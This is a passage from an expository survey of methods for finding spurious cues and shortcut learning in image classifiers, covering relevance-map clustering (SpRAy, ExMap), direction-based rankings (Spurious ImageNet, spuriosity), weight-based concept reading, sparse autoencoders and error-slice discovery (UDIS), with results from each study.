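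But the researchers already knew about the tag from inspecting maps by hand, so the horse class shows only that SpRAy can recover a known shortcut. The aeroplane class is better evidence that it can discover unknown ones, because a manual check of the maps for all 20 classes had missed what SpRAy found there. The neural network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the border pixels. Around aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue. SpRAy revealed a cluster in which the relevance fell on the padding, and changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

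Maps can help to interpret a difference in performance. The neural network's results on horses also varied with the presence of a hurdle, but its maps put the relevance on the jumping horse and its rider, so it may not have used the hurdle as a cue. Photographs with hurdles tend to show the horse from the front in mid-jump, and this pose could account for the difference.

A cue that a model uses for every image of a class may not split the class into clusters. The Fisher vector classifier relied on the water for almost all boats, and the average map for the class showed this. Anyone using SpRAy therefore has to examine the largest cluster as well as the small, unusual ones.

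### Ranking the thousand classes of ImageNet

Comparing eigenvalues by eye is practical for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 in ImageNet. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, replaced this step with a score for how well the clusters in a class separate. The score comes from Fisher discriminant analysis, which compares the scatter between clusters with the scatter within them:

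S_between = Σₖ (μₖ − μ)(μₖ − μ)ᵀ

S_within = Σₖ Σ (x − μₖ)(x − μₖ)ᵀ, where the inner sum covers the members x of cluster k

Each x is an image's description by the leading eigenvectors, μₖ is the centre of cluster k, and μ is the overall mean. Along a single axis, the comparison is the ratio of the scatter between clusters to the scatter within them. If the points 0 and 1 form one cluster and 9 and 10 another, the two scatters are 40.5 and 1, a ratio of 40.5. For the clusters {0, 4} and {6, 10}, they are 18 and 16, a ratio of about 1.1. Anders and colleagues calculated the separability of several clusterings of each class and ranked the classes by the average, τ.

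They first tested the method on handwritten digits. They made ten versions of the dataset, each with a distinctive colour on 20% of the images of one digit, and trained a network on each version. To see whether a network relied on the colour, they applied it to every validation image. For 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, accuracy fell from 98–99% to below 30%, and τ was high. But τ was sometimes misleading. The network for 8 often mistook coloured digits for eights, although its τ was close to zero. For 1, τ was high even though the colour caused comparatively little confusion.

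On ImageNet, the researchers computed maps for VGG-16 and looked for suspicious cues by hand in three sets of classes: the 20 with the highest τ, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, a higher τ was a good indicator of a suspicious cue. In the other two sets, the ranking was close to chance, and the bottom 20 also contained some suspicious cues. The researchers judged for themselves which cues were suspicious, so these results measure agreement with their judgement, not with an independent list of shortcuts.

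The clusters they examined included:

- **Laptop.** This class had a strikingly high τ because of a large cluster of nearly identical images. They showed the same computer-generated laptop from the same angle, with different patterns on its lid.
- **Garbage truck.** One cluster consisted of images with the same watermark.
- **Carton.** The images had two watermarks, one in Chinese characters across the centre and one in Latin letters at the bottom right. The second also appeared in other classes.
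- **Stole.** In one cluster, the relevance fell on the heads of mannequins wearing the garment.
- **Mountain bike.** One cluster had a grey border and a watermark.

Anders and colleagues also computed relevance at intermediate layers. Simple artefacts such as the border separated best at the input, while more complex ones tended to separate best deeper in the network. For swimming trunks, τ was highest at an intermediate layer. The two clusters that contributed most to τ showed valid examples of swimming trunks. The third showed men's bare upper bodies, which often accompany swimming trunks but do not define them. Only a person can recognise that the third cluster is suspicious, and someone who examined just the most separate cluster would have missed it.

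High relevance on an artefact also does not mean that the artefact has much effect elsewhere. Anders and colleagues added some of the artefacts to every validation image and tested a fine-tuned copy of the network. A jigsaw pattern made its accuracy collapse, but the garbage-truck watermark made little difference. (The jigsaw result is hard to interpret, since for many images in the class "jigsaw puzzle" the pattern is the only thing that identifies the class.)

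### Using the clusters as groups

If clusters of maps correspond to the true groups, they should also be useful for retraining. In *ExMap*, Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024) compared retraining using these clusters with retraining using GEORGE's clusters of embeddings. They computed LRP maps for the validation images, clustered the maps of all classes together, and then divided each cluster by class label. Clustering each class separately, as SpRAy does, gave worse results, possibly because pooling the classes provides more examples of each background.

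They then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 using groups from different sources. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. C-MNIST contains coloured digits. UrbanCars contains city and country cars, and the cue is the background in one version and an accompanying object in the other.

| Dataset | Standard training | GEORGE's clusters | ExMap's clusters | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
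| Waterbirds | 76.8 | 91.7 | 92.5 | 92.1 |
| CelebA, blond hair | 41.1 | 83.3 | 84.4 | 86.9 |
| C-MNIST | 39.6 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 74.2 |
| UrbanCars, background | 55.6 | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.5 |
| UrbanCars, object | 50.8 | 76.9 | 79.2 | 84.7 |

ExMap did better than GEORGE on every dataset, but only by 0.8 to 2.3 points. Using either method's clusters gave most of the benefit of using the true groups. The choice of clustering algorithm mattered even less. On Waterbirds, clustering the maps with k-means or spectral clustering gave results within 0.1 points of each other.

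ExMap's advantage over GEORGE was much larger when the cars had both cues at once. After standard training, accuracy on cars with an unusual background and an unusual object was 69.0 points below the average. Retraining reduced this gap to 63.4 points with GEORGE's clusters, 30.7 with ExMap's clusters, and 14.2 with the true groups.

However, retraining is only an indirect test of how well the clusters match the true groups. On Waterbirds images with the background removed, the network retrained with ExMap's groups was 78.5% accurate, while the one retrained with the true groups was only 64.7% accurate. No clusters can match the true groups better than the groups themselves, so accuracy after retraining must depend on more than the quality of the match.

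### Grouping by concepts instead of pixels

A pixel map shows where the relevance is, so the same cue produces different maps when it appears in different places. Grouping images by these maps therefore works better for cues with a fixed position, such as a tag in the corner or padding at the edge. Concept relevance propagation, an extension of LRP, restricts the calculation to chosen channels of a layer. A channel is a set of units that respond to the same kind of pattern in different parts of the image, and in deep layers some channels correspond to recognisable things such as a mouth or a watermark. Adding up the relevance in each channel gives a list of how much each concept contributed, wherever it appears in the image.

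Prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX) fit a Gaussian mixture model to these concept relevances separately for each class, so that each component describes a typical combination of concepts behind the prediction. The mixture model serves the same purpose as in GEORGE, but it describes what contributed to the score rather than everything the embedding encodes.

### A test with ten exceptions per thousand images

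The copyright tag was on about a fifth of the horses, and the colour was on a fifth of the images of one digit. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy with far fewer exceptions. They wanted to know whether it could supply the group labels that many retraining methods need, and they used five datasets:

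| Dataset | Task | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small red square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer metastases? | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle at the primordial or the growing stage? | Size of the follicle |

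The Follicles dataset has 1,507 images and a correlation that arose naturally. For each of the other four datasets, Delzer and Bender made two versions, each with 1,000 images, 500 per class. In the symmetric version, 490 images of each class had the form of the cue usual for that class, and 10 had the form usual for the other class. In the asymmetric version, the two forms were split 250 to 250 in one class and 490 to 10 in the other. Since 200 of the 1,000 images were for validation, each rare group of 10 had 8 training images and 2 validation images.

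They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on each dataset, and most of the networks relied heavily on the cue. Worst-group test accuracy on the symmetric versions was 1.8% for Squares, 7.3% for Smiling and 9.2% for Camelyon17, but 38.2% for Blond, perhaps because gender is a more complex cue that involves many facial features.

The table below shows how well SpRAy recovered the rare groups. Each true group had 10 members. The third column gives the number of images SpRAy assigned to the group, and the last column gives how many of them belonged there, calculated from the reported percentages.

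| Dataset | Rare group | Assigned | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Dark square, dark background | 10 | 10 |
| Squares, symmetric | Bright square, bright background | 11 | 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric | Bright square, dark background | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | Not smiling, bold watermark | 30 | 6 |
| Smiling, symmetric | Smiling, faint watermark | 12 | 7 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | Smiling, bold watermark | no usable labels | – |
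| Blond, both versions | All rare groups | no usable labels | – |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | Healthy, second hospital | no usable labels | – |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | Metastases, first hospital | 11 | 8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | Metastases, second hospital | 11 | 9 |

(The text of the study names symmetric Smiling as the version without usable labels, but its tables give results for that version and none for the asymmetric one.)

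The labels were nearly perfect for background brightness. Only 6 of the 30 images (20%) assigned to the group showing people not smiling, with a bold watermark, belonged there. For gender, the researchers obtained no usable labels. On Follicles, between 63% and 97% of the images in each group were correctly assigned.

The failure on the watermarks contrasts with SpRAy's original success, which was finding a similar tag in horse photographs. Those photographs either had the tag or did not, whereas every image in Smiling had a watermark and only its opacity varied. The exceptions were also much rarer, at one image in fifty within a class.

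Rarity cannot explain all of the errors, though. In asymmetric Camelyon17, the healthy images came from the two hospitals in equal numbers, yet only 71% of the images assigned to one hospital and 65% of those assigned to the other were correctly placed, compared with about 50% for guessing. The network relied less on the cue here (worst-group accuracy was 42.1%) than in the symmetric version, which may have made the explanations less distinct.

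Even the good labels required a lot of manual work. Delzer and Bender tried k-means, agglomerative clustering, DBSCAN and HDBSCAN, but only DBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions, occasionally gave usable labels. They suspect that the algorithms worked poorly because the groups were so unequal. So they plotted the images in two dimensions with UMAP and t-SNE, a similar method, and outlined the clusters by hand. UMAP usually separated the groups more sharply than t-SNE but also broke the large group into fragments, which could mislead someone who did not know how many groups to expect.

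The choice of layer made the greatest difference. An intermediate layer worked best for Squares, and one of the last layers worked best for most of the other data. This broadly agrees with what Anders and colleagues found about simple and complex artefacts, but choosing a layer still took trial and error. Readable maps did not guarantee good clusters. On CelebA, clear maps often failed to produce useful clusters, while unattractive maps of Squares separated the groups well. The maps probably need to be consistent within a group and different between groups.

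Delzer and Bender knew which cue they were looking for, so they could recognise a good plot. They acknowledge that someone without this knowledge might not have found the same clusters.

In some cases, SpRAy produced clear clusters based on something other than the cue being tested. A few Camelyon17 images from one hospital had a black bar across part of them, and in the symmetric sample all of these images showed healthy tissue. They formed a more conspicuous cluster than the images with the unusual colour cast. In Blond, the plots often grouped people by background colour instead of gender. These clusters count as failures in a test of whether SpRAy can recover a chosen cue, but they may have revealed real shortcuts. Delzer and Bender had no labels for the bar or the background colour, so they could not measure how the networks performed on the corresponding groups.

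### Cues that maps may not reveal

Adebayo and colleagues object that explanations may not reveal a spurious cue to someone who does not already know what it is. This objection applies to much of the evidence for SpRAy, because Lapuschkin and colleagues knew about the copyright tag, Anders and colleagues coloured the digits themselves, and Delzer and Bender chose the cues they were trying to recover.

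A pixel map shows where the relevance fell but not which property of those pixels mattered. If a network uses the colour cast of a tissue sample, the relevance may fall on the same cells that a pathologist would examine, and the map will look reasonable. Background texture and colour cast can occupy the same pixels, so a map cannot show which of them the network used. Delzer and Bender note that relevances from deeper layers can separate such overlapping cues, although they are harder to interpret as pictures.

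A map may also not reflect the model faithfully. Anders and colleagues cite research showing that one can manipulate a network to make its maps arbitrary while its predictions stay the same. Ordinary training is not designed to do this, but the result means that a plausible map does not prove how the network reached its prediction.

The main reply is that a large set of maps can show a pattern that isn't obvious in any single map. Relevance at the edge of one aeroplane photograph looks like noise, but it needs explaining when a whole cluster shows it. The padding is the strongest example, because the researchers had already looked at individual maps and missed it. The ImageNet watermarks also support this, since nobody had added them for the experiment.

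However, collecting more maps helps only if the cue shows up consistently in them. The network for the digit 8 often misclassified coloured digits as eights, but its maps did not separate the coloured images from the white ones. A class whose maps form a single cluster may therefore still contain a shortcut.

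## Ranking the images of a class along directions instead of splitting them into clusters

Assigning each image to one cluster suits a cue that is either present or absent, but many cues vary by degree. Water can fill the frame behind a bird or show only as a strip at the bottom, and the watermarks that SpRAy had trouble separating differed only in opacity. If the amount of water varies smoothly, k-means will still split the images somewhere, putting nearly identical ones in different clusters.

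Clustering has a different problem when a class contains several cues, because each combination of cues forms its own group. Suppose a class has 1,300 training images, about the usual number in ImageNet, and two independent cues appear in 15% and 20% of them. The images then form four groups of 884, 221, 156 and 39, and the algorithm has to isolate the 39 images that contain both cues. Five such cues would produce 32 groups.

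Directions avoid both problems. A direction is a unit vector v in embedding space, and an image's score is the dot product of v with its embedding, which measures how far the image lies along v. If the network encodes each cue roughly linearly, five cues need only five directions, and one image can score high on several of them. Sorting the images of a class by their scores along one direction puts those with the most of that cue at one end and those with the least at the other.

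### Principal components of a class

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most. The first component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) applied PCA separately to each ImageNet class. It analysed contributions to the class score instead of raw embeddings, so its components depend on the final layer's weights.

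Let φ(x) be the embedding of image x, and let wₖ and bₖ be the final layer's weights and constant term for class k. The calculation has four steps:

1. Multiply each entry of the embedding by its weight: ψₖ(x) = wₖ ⊙ φ(x), where ⊙ means entry by entry.
2. Average ψₖ(x) over the training images of the class to get ψ̄ₖ, and subtract this mean from each image's ψₖ(x).
3. Compute the covariance matrix C = Σ (ψₖ(x) − ψ̄ₖ)(ψₖ(x) − ψ̄ₖ)ᵀ over the same images. Its eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … are the components, sorted from the largest eigenvalue down.
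4. Compute what each component adds to the class score: αₗ(x) = ⟨1, vₗ⟩ ⟨ψₖ(x) − ψ̄ₖ, vₗ⟩, where ⟨1, vₗ⟩ is the sum of the entries of vₗ.

The class score is then fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₗ(x) + ⟨1, ψ̄ₖ⟩ + bₖ, and only the α terms differ between images.

In the earlier example with a weight of 1 for the bird and 3 for the background, the contributions were (1, 3) for a waterbird on water and (1, −3) for one on land. If 95% of the waterbirds are on water, the mean is (1, 2.7). Only the second entry varies, so the first principal component is (0, 1), the background. The value of α is 0.3 for the birds on water and −5.7 for those on land. Adding the mean's entries, 1 + 2.7, to α gives scores of 4 and −2, which match 1 + 3 and 1 − 3. If the background's weight were 0, PCA would find no variation.

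A ResNet-50 has 2,048 components per class, too many to inspect. Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 with the most variance and generated a picture for each by starting from a plain grey image and changing its pixels, within a limit, to maximize α. They then kept the ten components whose pictures the network assigned to the class with the most confidence. The network had to be adversarially robust, meaning its training included images altered to make it fail, because this procedure produces meaningless noise with an ordinary network.

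One person then looked at each component's generated picture, the five training images with the highest α, and heatmaps for all six. They marked a component as spurious if the picture mainly showed something other than the class, the five images consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps fell mostly outside the class object. They marked 337 of the 10,000 components. A second person checked these and removed the ones they disagreed with, leaving 322 components in 233 classes.

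For hummingbirds, the second component corresponded to bird feeders. A feeder is visible in 15% of the training images, and another 15% show part of one. A cluster boundary would be arbitrary for these partly visible feeders.

### When the cue alone produces the label

People also use context to recognize objects, so Neuhaus and colleagues do not regard every spurious feature as a problem. They call a feature harmful if it can make the network predict the class when the class object is absent.

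This can happen in two ways. In a spurious class extension, the network applies the label to images that show only the cue. It labels empty bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. These errors may never affect test accuracy, because the test set may contain no such images. With a spurious shared feature, the cue appears in two classes but is more common in one. Jets of water appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so the network labels many fountains as fireboats. The bird feeder has both effects, since the network also labels bees on a feeder as hummingbirds.

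To measure this, the researchers built the Spurious ImageNet dataset. They chose 100 of the spurious components, each from a different class, and ranked photographs from OpenImages, a collection of 9 million, by α. For each component they selected 75 images that showed the cue without the class object. Two people had to agree that each image met this condition, and at least two of four chosen networks had to predict the class for it.

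They then measured how well a network's predicted probability for the class separates real test images of the class from these images, using the AUC. An AUC well below 1 indicates reliance on the cue. The table gives the average AUC over the 100 classes for three networks. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes.

| Network | Trained on ImageNet | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet-21k |
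|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |

The larger dataset probably helps because some of the cues, including bird feeders, are classes in it. The robust ResNet-50 that supplied the components scored only 0.630. It was also one of the four networks used to select the images, which might have lowered its score, but this is probably not the main reason the score is low, because another robust ResNet-50 that was not used in the selection scored 0.651.

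Neuhaus and colleagues also removed the positive contributions of the spurious components from the class scores. This raised the robust network's AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 57.4% to 56.8%. The components therefore accounted for only part of the spurious cues' influence.

### Salient ImageNet and spuriosity rankings

A single unit of the embedding is a simpler choice of direction. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) ranked the units of a robust ResNet-50 by their importance for each class. They defined importance as the unit's average activation over the training images that the network assigns to the class, multiplied by the unit's weight. They then asked crowd workers what each of the five most important units responded to.

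The class-wise PCA uses these same products, but it finds variation around the mean, whereas Singla and Feizi selected units with a high mean contribution. A cue in almost every image of a class raises the mean but adds little variance, so it should be easier to find among the selected units. A cue in 15% of the images should be easier to find with PCA. Neuhaus and colleagues compared the two methods on the same network. For hummingbirds, the top five units responded to similar sets of images and did not reveal the feeder, while the top five PCA components covered more varied images, including those with the feeder.

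Five workers judged each unit by looking at the five images that activated it most, along with heatmaps and copies of the images altered to strengthen whatever the unit detects. They each decided whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background, and their majority answer decided the label. Across 232 classes, they marked 160 of 1,160 units as spurious.

Five images are a small sample, so Singla and Feizi ran a second study using the 65 images in the class that most activated each unit. Workers compared heatmaps for the top five and bottom five of these 65 images. For 152 of the 160 spurious units (95%), most workers said both sets highlighted the same thing.

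An earlier method, Barlow, selected units whose activation helped to predict the model's mistakes. Singla and Feizi avoided this because a cue that leads to correct answers has little connection with mistakes. For example, a standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of drakes correctly. Adding noise to the regions highlighted by any one of the spurious units, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while adding it to the regions for units that responded to the bird lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points.

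Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, took over this procedure and extended it to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Of the 5,000 pairs of class and unit, workers marked 630 as spurious, in 357 classes. What Moayeri and colleagues added was a way to rank every image in a class:

spuriosity(x) = (1/|S|) Σ (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ)/σᵢ, summed over the units i in S

Here S is the set of units marked spurious for the class, rᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation over the class. If S has two units, one 2 standard deviations above its mean and the other 0.5 below, the spuriosity is (2 − 0.5)/2 = 0.75. For otters, the highest-ranked images show a lot of water and the lowest-ranked show otters on land.

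When a class has several cues, averaging can give an image with a strong first cue and no second cue the same score as an image with a moderate amount of both. Anyone interested in a particular cue would have to rank the class's images by the activation of that cue's unit alone.

### The spurious gap

Once the images of a class are ranked by spuriosity, it is easy to measure how much a model depends on the spurious cues. Moayeri and colleagues define the spurious gap as the model's accuracy on the k images with the highest spuriosity minus its accuracy on the k with the lowest. They used k = 10, out of 50 validation images per class.

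Moayeri and colleagues tested 89 models, and all of them did worse on images at the low end of the rankings, by 10 to 30 points on average over the classes. The variance of these gaps was about three times as large between classes as between models. Models also tended to have large gaps on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. They conclude that the training data influence these biases far more than the choice of architecture or training method.

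The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it may seem, because every model was tested on the same twenty images in each class. If a few of the low-ranked images are difficult for some other reason, the gap will be larger for every model. Retraining gives better evidence that the rankings capture something the models use. Adjusting only the final layer on the 100 lowest-ranked training images of each class reduced the gap by 10 to 20 points in five models, while lowering overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Using the same number of randomly chosen images did not produce this reduction in the gap.

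In 15.7% of the classes, the gap was negative, so models did better without the cue. For car wheels, accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the images with the highest spuriosity. These photographs tend to show much of the car, so the network may reasonably predict a type of car instead. As with the fountains and fireboats, the cue is more strongly associated with another class. This is common, since 63.8% of the spurious features are also part of another class's definition. A negative gap can also point to doubtful labels.

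The method can reuse a robust network on new datasets. For Waterbirds, Moayeri and colleagues kept the network they had used on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer. Some of the important units responded entirely to the background, and the lowest-ranked waterbirds were the ones on land. On CelebA, where gender is the intended spurious cue, they found units that responded to faces instead of hair. The highest-ranked and lowest-ranked people differed in skin colour, which suggests a racial bias that the benchmark's group labels do not record.

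### Looking at the middle of the class score

The simplest ranking uses the class score. Its top images are not very informative about shortcuts because they usually have everything the model associates with the class. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan, 2024) recommends looking at images with scores near zero.

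They demonstrated the idea with white squares, ovals and hearts on a black background. About 60% of the squares in the training set were on the left, compared with the third expected by chance. The six images with the highest score for "square" were all large squares, with no sign of a preference for the left. Of six randomly chosen images with scores near zero, three were other shapes on the left and three were squares, some of which were not on the left.

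The example of standard training with two features, V₁ and V₂, shows why the middle is useful. The score V₁ + V₂ was 8 and −8 for the common subclasses but −2 and 2 for the rare ones. When the cue and the object disagree, their contributions partly cancel, so the image's score is near zero.

On CelebA, O'Mahony and colleagues took the 2,000 images nearest zero for each of the two classes. After removing duplicates, they had 3,839 of the 162,770 training images, which included 55% of the model's errors. They set aside 1,679 of these because their labels were contradicted by a second model, which answers questions about images. They then divided the rest into three clusters with k-means. One contained photographs with odd lighting and other unusual features, and another contained women with hair between blond and brown. The third contained blond people with short hair or large chins, including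 many of the blond men. Clustering the whole training set in the same way revealed no spurious pattern, so the ranking had removed enough ordinary images for clustering to reveal one.

Retraining the final layer with the third cluster raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8% to 85.5%. O'Mahony and colleagues compare this with 53.7% for GEORGE, but GEORGE did not rely on a person to choose between clusters, and it reached 87.3% with BiT embeddings. Images also gather near zero for reasons unrelated to a shortcut, as two of the three clusters show. If every training image of a class carries the cue, the middle of the ranking may contain no exceptions.

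### Reading cues from the weights

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) introduced BEE, which does not need exceptions because it ranks words instead of images. BEE uses a network such as CLIP, which embeds text and images in the same space. A linear classifier's weights for a class are also a vector in this space, so BEE can compare them directly with the embedding of any word.

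Păduraru and colleagues begin by setting the weights for each class to the embedding of its name. They then train the weights on the labelled images, during which the weights move towards whatever helps to predict the class. Meanwhile, a captioning model describes the training images, and a program extracts keywords from the captions. A language model and WordNet, a dictionary of related words, remove any that refer to the classes themselves. Each remaining concept c gets a score for class k:

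s = wₖ·M(c) − min wⱼ·M(c), with the minimum over all classes j

where M(c) is the concept's embedding. With two classes, this is how much closer the concept is to one class than to the other. With 1,000 classes, a concept that suits many of them can score high for all of these, because the formula subtracts only the smallest similarity. To decide how many concepts to keep, BEE plots the sorted scores, draws a straight line from the first to the last, and cuts the list where the curve falls furthest below the line.

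For waterbirds, the list included "water", "lake", "boat" and "lifeguard". For the ImageNet class "fire truck", it included "firemen". Păduraru and colleagues tested the effect of adding firemen to pictures of peafowl, using 1,000 generated images per prompt, which they checked by hand. Their CLIP classifier recognised every peafowl pictured alone but only 5.3% of those pictured with firemen, and it labelled 93.4% of the images with firemen as fire trucks. The effect on other networks varied widely. A ResNet-50 recognised 30.1% of the peafowl pictured with firemen, and a Swin transformer recognised 81.5%.

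Any added object can distract a classifier, so it matters what share of the wrong answers go to the class that BEE linked to the object. When the researchers placed shrimp and pasta near a Bernese mountain dog, accuracy fell from 99.8% to 10.6%. Only 37.2% of the answers were "American lobster", the class that BEE had linked to shrimp, and more than half were other wrong classes.

They also removed all the bias-conflicting images from the Waterbirds training set. A linear classifier trained on the remaining images had a worst-group accuracy of 43.2%. Penalising it for favouring either class on the concepts BEE had listed raised this to 57.9%, while using randomly chosen concepts raised it to 46.6%. BEE had therefore identified relevant cues even though the training set contained no exceptions to them. On CelebA, the same penalty raised worst-group accuracy only from 9.6% to 10.4%.

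Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, also read cues from weights, but in the intermediate layers of vision transformers. They train a second network to imitate those layers using a small number of active concepts at a time, then calculate how strongly each concept feeds into the one for the class. They count a concept as spurious if this connection is strong but the two are seldom active together. For freight cars and hummingbirds, the method recovered graffiti and bird feeders, the same cues that Neuhaus and colleagues had found in a different network. Under this rule, however, a strongly connected concept that is frequently present counts as genuine, so a background that appears in nearly every image of a class could pass as part of the object. Chen and colleagues combine images from three datasets to reduce this risk.

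### Separating cues that share a unit

A single unit can respond to several unrelated things, which limits any method that ranks images by individual units. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these things. It is a small network trained to convert an embedding into a longer vector with mostly zero entries, then reconstruct the embedding from that vector. Its loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the vector's entries.

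Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, used a sparse autoencoder to find the units that encode a known cue. They labelled a few images as having or lacking the cue, calculated the correlation between these labels and each unit of the autoencoder, and set the 1% of units with the highest correlations to zero. The classifier's original final layer then made its predictions from the reconstructed embedding.

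The labelled images can all come from one class, for example 25 waterbirds on water and 25 on land. This saves work, and since all 50 images have the same class label, a unit cannot correlate with the cue merely because it responds to the class. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent with these 50 labels. For comparison, the last column shows the accuracy after retraining the final layer with 100 labels, 25 from each combination of class and cue.

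| Network and dataset | Original | Units set to zero, 50 labels | Final layer retrained, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9 | 81.8 | 78.4 |
| ResNet-50, skin lesions | 33.5 | 74.3 | 20.6 |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2 | 45.6 | 58.4 |
| AlexNet, skin lesions | 38.6 | 51.6 | 47.0 |

The cue in the skin-lesion images is again the coloured patch. ResNet-50 improved markedly on these images, and Ahsan and colleagues obtained almost the same result with more labels, which suggests that a few units encode the patch clearly. The separation worked less well in AlexNet, an older network. The researchers also had a labelled validation set of 800 images, but they argue that users could do without one because accuracy hardly changed over a wide range of settings for the number of units removed.

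### How much human judgement the methods need

None of these methods asks anyone to label the cue in every training image, but the work that remains differs considerably:

| Work | What people do | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Neuhaus and colleagues | Judge ten components per class | About 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for ImageNet, plus a second check |
| Moayeri and colleagues | Five workers judge each of five units per class | 25 judgements per class |
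| O'Mahony and colleagues | Inspect clusters and decide which reveal an unacceptable weakness | 50 images per cluster |
| Păduraru and colleagues | Nothing until the list of concepts is ready | Depends on how many concepts they test |
| Ahsan and colleagues | Name a cue and label images for it | From 50 images |

Moayeri and colleagues paid workers $0.10 per judgement, or about $8 an hour, which implies that each judgement took roughly 45 seconds. One machine-learning researcher went through all ten components of a class in the same time.

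The sparse autoencoder needs the fewest labels, but it only helps locate a shortcut inside a network once someone suspects the cue. BEE relies mostly on a language model to filter the concepts. *SpurLens* (2025), a later method for models that answer questions about images, relies on a language model even more. GPT-4 proposes 32 possible cues for each class, and the method ranks the images by an object detector's score for each cue. The rankings are easy to interpret, but they miss any cue that GPT-4 does not propose. Automatic filters can also let through words that are not cues. For people who are not blond, BEE's list included "dark", which may just describe their hair.

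Singla and Feizi acknowledge that workers who judge features from heatmaps and generated pictures may not recognise cues without a location in the image, such as gender. Even for visible cues, the number of features judged spurious depends on the question people are asked. Moayeri and colleagues asked whether a unit responded to something outside the main object and counted 630 spurious features, while Neuhaus and colleagues looked for cues strong enough to produce the label on their own and counted 322. For the class "space bar", the workers in Singla and Feizi's study marked all five units as spurious, although a space bar is nearly always part of a keyboard.

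## Searching for clusters with low accuracy

Judging every cluster or direction in every class takes a lot of work, and many are harmless. The classifier's errors can narrow the search. A classifier that relies on a shortcut often misclassifies images that lack the usual cue. If these images look alike, as waterbirds on land do, they should form a cluster with unusually low accuracy.

Researchers call this search slice discovery. It needs class labels but no labels for the cue, and nobody has to suspect the cue in advance. It also finds failures that matter in use. For example, a doctor would want to know that a classifier misses many untreated cases of pneumothorax, whatever the reason. *LADDER* (2024) defines error slices within a single class. The images of a class that lack some attribute, such as a chest drain, form an error slice if their error rate is much higher than that of the whole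 class.

The search needs held-out images, because a large network may make almost no errors on its training set. The proportions of the groups in the held-out set also matter. If a classifier gets 95% of waterbirds on water and 60% of waterbirds on land right, 89% of the misclassified waterbirds in the Waterbirds test set, where the two groups are the same size, would be on land. In a set with the training proportions, 1,057 on water to 56 on land, only 30% would be. Later methods such as FACTS therefore strengthen the shortcut before they cluster.

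### UDIS

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had already used error rates to choose between clusters. Krishnakumar, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *UDIS*, turned the idea into a tool for finding failures that nobody had identified in advance. It has six steps:

1. Compute the embedding of every test image at the penultimate layer.
2. Merge the embeddings with Ward's method until one cluster contains them all. The merges form a tree, and each level of the tree is a possible set of clusters.
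3. Cut the tree where the average silhouette score is highest. The score rises and then falls as clusters merge, so a binary search can find the peak. UDIS treats a branch without any errors as one cluster, and it requires clusters of 5 to 100 images so that a person can look through them.
4. Discard every cluster whose accuracy exceeds two thirds of the overall accuracy. If the overall accuracy is 92%, the limit is 61.3%.
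5. Sort the remaining clusters from the lowest accuracy upwards, and show a heatmap for each image. The heatmaps come from Grad-CAM, which weights each channel of the last convolutional layer by its effect on the class score, adds up the channels and keeps the positive part.
6. Beside each cluster, show the nearest cluster with high accuracy, using the distance between their mean embeddings. Whatever differs between the two may explain the errors.

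Krishnakumar and colleagues noticed that in tasks with two classes, clusters below 50% accuracy reflected systematic errors. They set the limit higher to include less obvious problems. However, a small cluster can fall below the limit by chance. If a classifier with 92% accuracy made its errors at random, 5.4% of clusters of five images would fall below it, since two errors are enough. Fewer than 0.01% of clusters of twenty would. UDIS sorts through hundreds of clusters, so low accuracy in a very small one is weak evidence of a systematic error.

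In the first experiment, a ResNet-50 trained to recognise smiling in CelebA reached 92% accuracy. In one low-accuracy cluster, the heatmaps highlighted an artefact above the person's head. The high-accuracy cluster beside it contained similar artefacts, but its heatmaps highlighted the mouth. In another low-accuracy cluster, the heatmaps highlighted the area around the collarbone.

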